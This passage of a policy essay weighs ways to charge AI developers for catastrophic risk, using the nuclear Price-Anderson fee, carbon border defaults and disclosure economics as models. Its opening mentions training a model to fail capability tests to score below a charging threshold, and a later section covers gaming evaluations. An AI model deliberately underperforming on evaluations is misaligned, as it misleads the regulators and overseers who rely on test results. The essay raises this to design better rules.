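Charging by capability level gives developers a reason to score just below a boundary. Suppose a developer owes $10 million for a model below the High level and $100 million for one that reaches it. A developer just over the boundary could save $90 million by getting a slightly lower score, perhaps by training the model to fail the tasks in the test. Splitting the increase into nine steps of $10 million would cut the saving at each boundary to $10 million. The regulator would then need evaluations fine enough to separate ten levels, though, and companies have trouble separating even a few. In May 2025 Anthropic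 applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

The government would also have to replace the companies' own definitions of the levels with common ones, and add a credit for safeguards.

### Revenue and tokens sold

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York adopted the same threshold when it amended the RAISE Act. The threshold is useful because it spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company that gives away an open-weight model may earn almost nothing from it, and a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for internal use may have no sales at all.

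A charge on revenue would also fall whenever prices did. If a developer halved its prices and sold the same amount of service, its revenue would halve while its model ran just as much. A charge on tokens would avoid this. It also would not fall when developers made their models more efficient, as a charge on operations would. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that comes to need half as many operations to write 1,000 tokens. A tax on operations would halve, although the model does the same work.

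But the same sentence becomes a different number of tokens in different models and languages, so Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for each family of models. They would also exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging investment. A risk charge would have to include those sales, because an agent can cause as much damage in a bank's network as on a private customer's computer. It would still be hard to charge firms that run open models on their own machines.

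Like running hours, tokens suit harm from a model's own behaviour better than misuse, since a terrorist needs only one account.

### The nuclear indemnity fee

The United States has long charged nuclear reactor owners by a proxy for catastrophic risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay up to $500 million if a reactor accident did more damage than the owner's insurance covered. In return, owners paid a yearly fee, which the U.S. Code still sets at $30 for every thousand kilowatts of a commercial reactor's thermal capacity, the heat it can produce. The owner of a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity would therefore pay $90,000 a year for the full $500 million of coverage. That fee would equal the government's expected payout if an accident used up the whole amount about once in 5,600 reactor-years.

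Thermal capacity is easy to observe because it is written in the reactor's licence. Reducing it is costly because the reactor would make less electricity. It is harder to judge whether capacity follows risk, but a 2021 draft report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a rough check. For several plants, the report lists the owner's estimates of the cost of the costliest possible accident and how often to expect it. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost to compare with the fee at the full rate.

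| Reactor | Thermal capacity (megawatts) | Cost of the worst accident | Yearly chance | Expected cost per year | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Mile Point 1 | 1,850 | $6 billion | 1 in 320,000 | $19,000 | $56,000 |
| Indian Point 2 | 3,216 | $42 billion | 1 in 1.5 million | $27,000 | $96,000 |
| Indian Point 3 | 3,216 | $37 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | $35,000 | $96,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 2 | 3,467 | $11 billion | 1 in 150,000 | $74,000 | $104,000 |
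| Waterford 3 | 3,716 | $30 billion | 1 in 530,000 | $56,000 | $111,000 |

The fee tracks expected accident cost better than one might expect. The smallest reactor has the lowest expected cost, the two largest have the highest, and expected cost per dollar of fee varies only by a factor of 2.5. This is partly luck, because accident costs vary sevenfold and probabilities tenfold, and in this small group the less costly accidents happen to be the more likely ones. The table also covers only one accident per reactor, and the owners made the estimates themselves.

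A fee based on capacity would give an owner no reason to run a particular reactor more safely, even if capacity predicted risk perfectly across reactors. Halving the chance of the worst accident at Nine Mile Point 2 would cut that accident's expected cost by $37,000 a year but leave the plant's fee unchanged. Trout argues that the fee can only have encouraged care in choosing the plant's maximum power when it was designed. A charge on training compute would likewise give a developer no reason to make a model safer except by using less compute.

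For a separate class of licence that includes research and medical reactors, Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider the type, size and location of the facility and other factors related to the hazard. The NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees* nevertheless charges reactors by thermal capacity, at rates that fall to $6 per thousand kilowatts where the government has promised less.

The rules for some smaller reactors' compulsory insurance are better because, according to the American Nuclear Society, they consider both thermal power and the population around the site. Population would help explain why an accident at Indian Point, in an urban area, would cost about four times as much as one at the rural Nine Mile Point 2. An AI charge could similarly depend on both a model's tested capability and who can use it, so that releasing the weights would raise the charge.

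The fee also shows how a fixed proxy goes out of date. Private insurance gradually replaced the government's indemnity for large reactors, which effectively ended in 1982. The owners of these reactors still pay at least $100 a year. That minimum has never risen with inflation, and the NRC spends about $45 to collect it. AI is changing faster than nuclear power did, so a charge per unit of compute would need revising much sooner.

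Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. According to Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), private insurers' engineers regularly inspect the plants, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects them. After its warnings were ignored in one case, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost his job. Owners of large reactors also have a reason to watch one another, because after a serious accident anywhere in the country each would owe up to $24.7 million a year per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). These arrangements made a crude fee tolerable by encouraging care, and an AI charge on a crude proxy would need similar support.

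### Presumptive charges

The government can also use a proxy to set a presumptive charge. This is a high default charge that a developer can lower by proving that its risk is smaller than the default assumes.

The European Union's carbon border charge works in a similar way. Importers of goods such as steel pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. If an importer has no verified figures from the foreign plant, the EU uses a default value, normally the average for the exporting country plus a mark-up. Suppose the default is 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and the carbon price is €80. An importer whose supplier emits 1.5 tons saves €80 per ton of steel by getting the figure verified, while one whose supplier emits 3 tons will use the default and pay for only 2.5.

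The EU AI Act's compute threshold works the same way but involves no payment. A developer who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its characteristics, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The economic idea of unravelling explains why this could work even if the regulator can't estimate each developer's risk itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to do so, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent.

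Suppose developers A, B and C have used the same amount of compute, and their models' expected harm is $10 million a year for A, $40 million for B and $70 million for C. The regulator knows the three figures but not which belongs to whom. It starts by charging everyone the average, $40 million. If proof is free, A proves its figure and saves $30 million. The average of the remaining two is $55 million, so the regulator raises the default to that, and B now saves $15 million by proving its figure. Only C is left, and the regulator can charge it $70 million without examining its model.

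However, the developer must pay for the trials, testers and outside evaluators needed for proof. The table compares a default that starts at the average with one fixed at $70 million, and the payments shown exclude the cost of proof.

| Cost of proof | Default is the average of those who stay silent | Default is always $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | A pays $10 million, B $40 million, C $70 million | The same |
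| $20 million | A pays $10 million, B and C $55 million each | A pays $10 million, B $40 million, C $70 million |
| $35 million | All pay $40 million | A pays $10 million, B and C $70 million each |

If proof costs $20 million, B won't pay for it to save $15 million, so B overpays by $15 million and C underpays by the same amount. If proof costs $35 million, nobody proves anything and the charge becomes a flat fee. The higher default makes proof worthwhile more often, but B then overpays by $30 million when proof costs $35 million. The higher default also increases spending on proof, which is wasted if the developers would have been equally careful without it.

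In real markets, buyers don't always assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold in the United States before nutrition labels became compulsory. All the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest dressings lost sales. Many shoppers had evidently not treated a missing label as a bad sign. A regulator can avoid this mistake, because the law can set in advance the charge for a developer that discloses nothing.

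### When proof fails

The default must be close to the highest plausible risk. If C's expected harm were $7 billion instead of $70 million, C would pay the $70 million default and say nothing. The regulator therefore has to decide how seriously to take the most worried experts. One member of the panel of five put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 50. Using that estimate would make the default $20 billion. Developers that couldn't afford to prove a lower figure, often the smaller ones, would have to withdraw their models.

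Some low risks also can't be proven to be low. Testers may be able to show that a filter stops 99% of attackers, but no current test can show that the yearly chance of losing control of a model is 1 in 100,000. If A's best evidence supported a figure no lower than $40 million, A would pay as much as B despite being safer. Where no developer can prove its risk is low, every developer pays the default, and the presumptive charge becomes a proxy charge with a high rate.

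The original argument also assumes that developers know their own risk, but some might stay silent because they haven't tested their models. This matters less for the charge than it would in a market, because a developer that hasn't tested its model pays the same default as one that knows its model is dangerous, and so has a reason to test.

Developers can also exploit errors in the tests. Suppose the correct charge for B's model is $40 million, the default is $50 million, and an evaluation is equally likely to give $20 million or $60 million. If B can see the result before deciding whether to submit it, it will submit only the low figure. It will then pay $20 million half the time and the default otherwise, an average of $35 million. If it can repeat the evaluation cheaply, it will nearly always pay $20 million. The regulator should require developers to register an evaluation before it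 starts and to accept the result even if it exceeds the default. B would then pay the correct amount on average.

### Mixing a proxy with an estimate

A mixed charge gives every developer a bill that is part proxy and part estimate:

charge = w × proxy charge + (1 − w) × estimated expected harm,

where w is the weight on the proxy. If w is one half and the proxy charge is $40 million for each of the three developers, A pays $25 million, B $40 million and C $55 million.

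Combining the proxy charge with the risk estimate reduces unintentional error. Suppose the proxy charge is typically off from the true expected harm by $60 million, the estimate is typically off by $80 million, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate mix gives the estimate a weight of 60² / (60² + 80²), or 36%, and is typically off by $48 million. The improvement is smaller if both tend to be wrong about the same models, for example because neither compute nor the panel's method reflects a hidden flaw.

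The mixed charge also weakens the motive to lie. With equal weights, a developer that understates its expected harm by $90 million saves $45 million, so the penalty needed to deter it halves. But the reward for safety also halves. If the charge were based fully on the estimate, a developer would gain by buying a safeguard that costs $60 million and removes $90 million of expected harm. It would not buy that safeguard under the mixed charge, which would fall by only $45 million.

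A presumptive charge keeps the full reward for developers that can prove their risk is low, and the regulator needs to examine only the developers that try to prove it. A mixed charge requires an estimate for every developer, including those with the worst evidence. The presumptive charge is therefore better for cyberattacks, where evaluators can test many of the steps. The default charge could depend on the model's tested hacking capability and on whether the developer has released the weights.

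For loss of control, developers have too little evidence to prove that the risk is low, and the estimates are mostly judgement. A charge based mostly on a proxy, and only partly on the risk estimate, would therefore be better. The proxy could combine the model's tested ability to act without supervision with the hours its agents run, and inspectors could check the precautions the proxy leaves out. Training compute would still be useful for deciding, before a model exists, which developers have to submit to testing.
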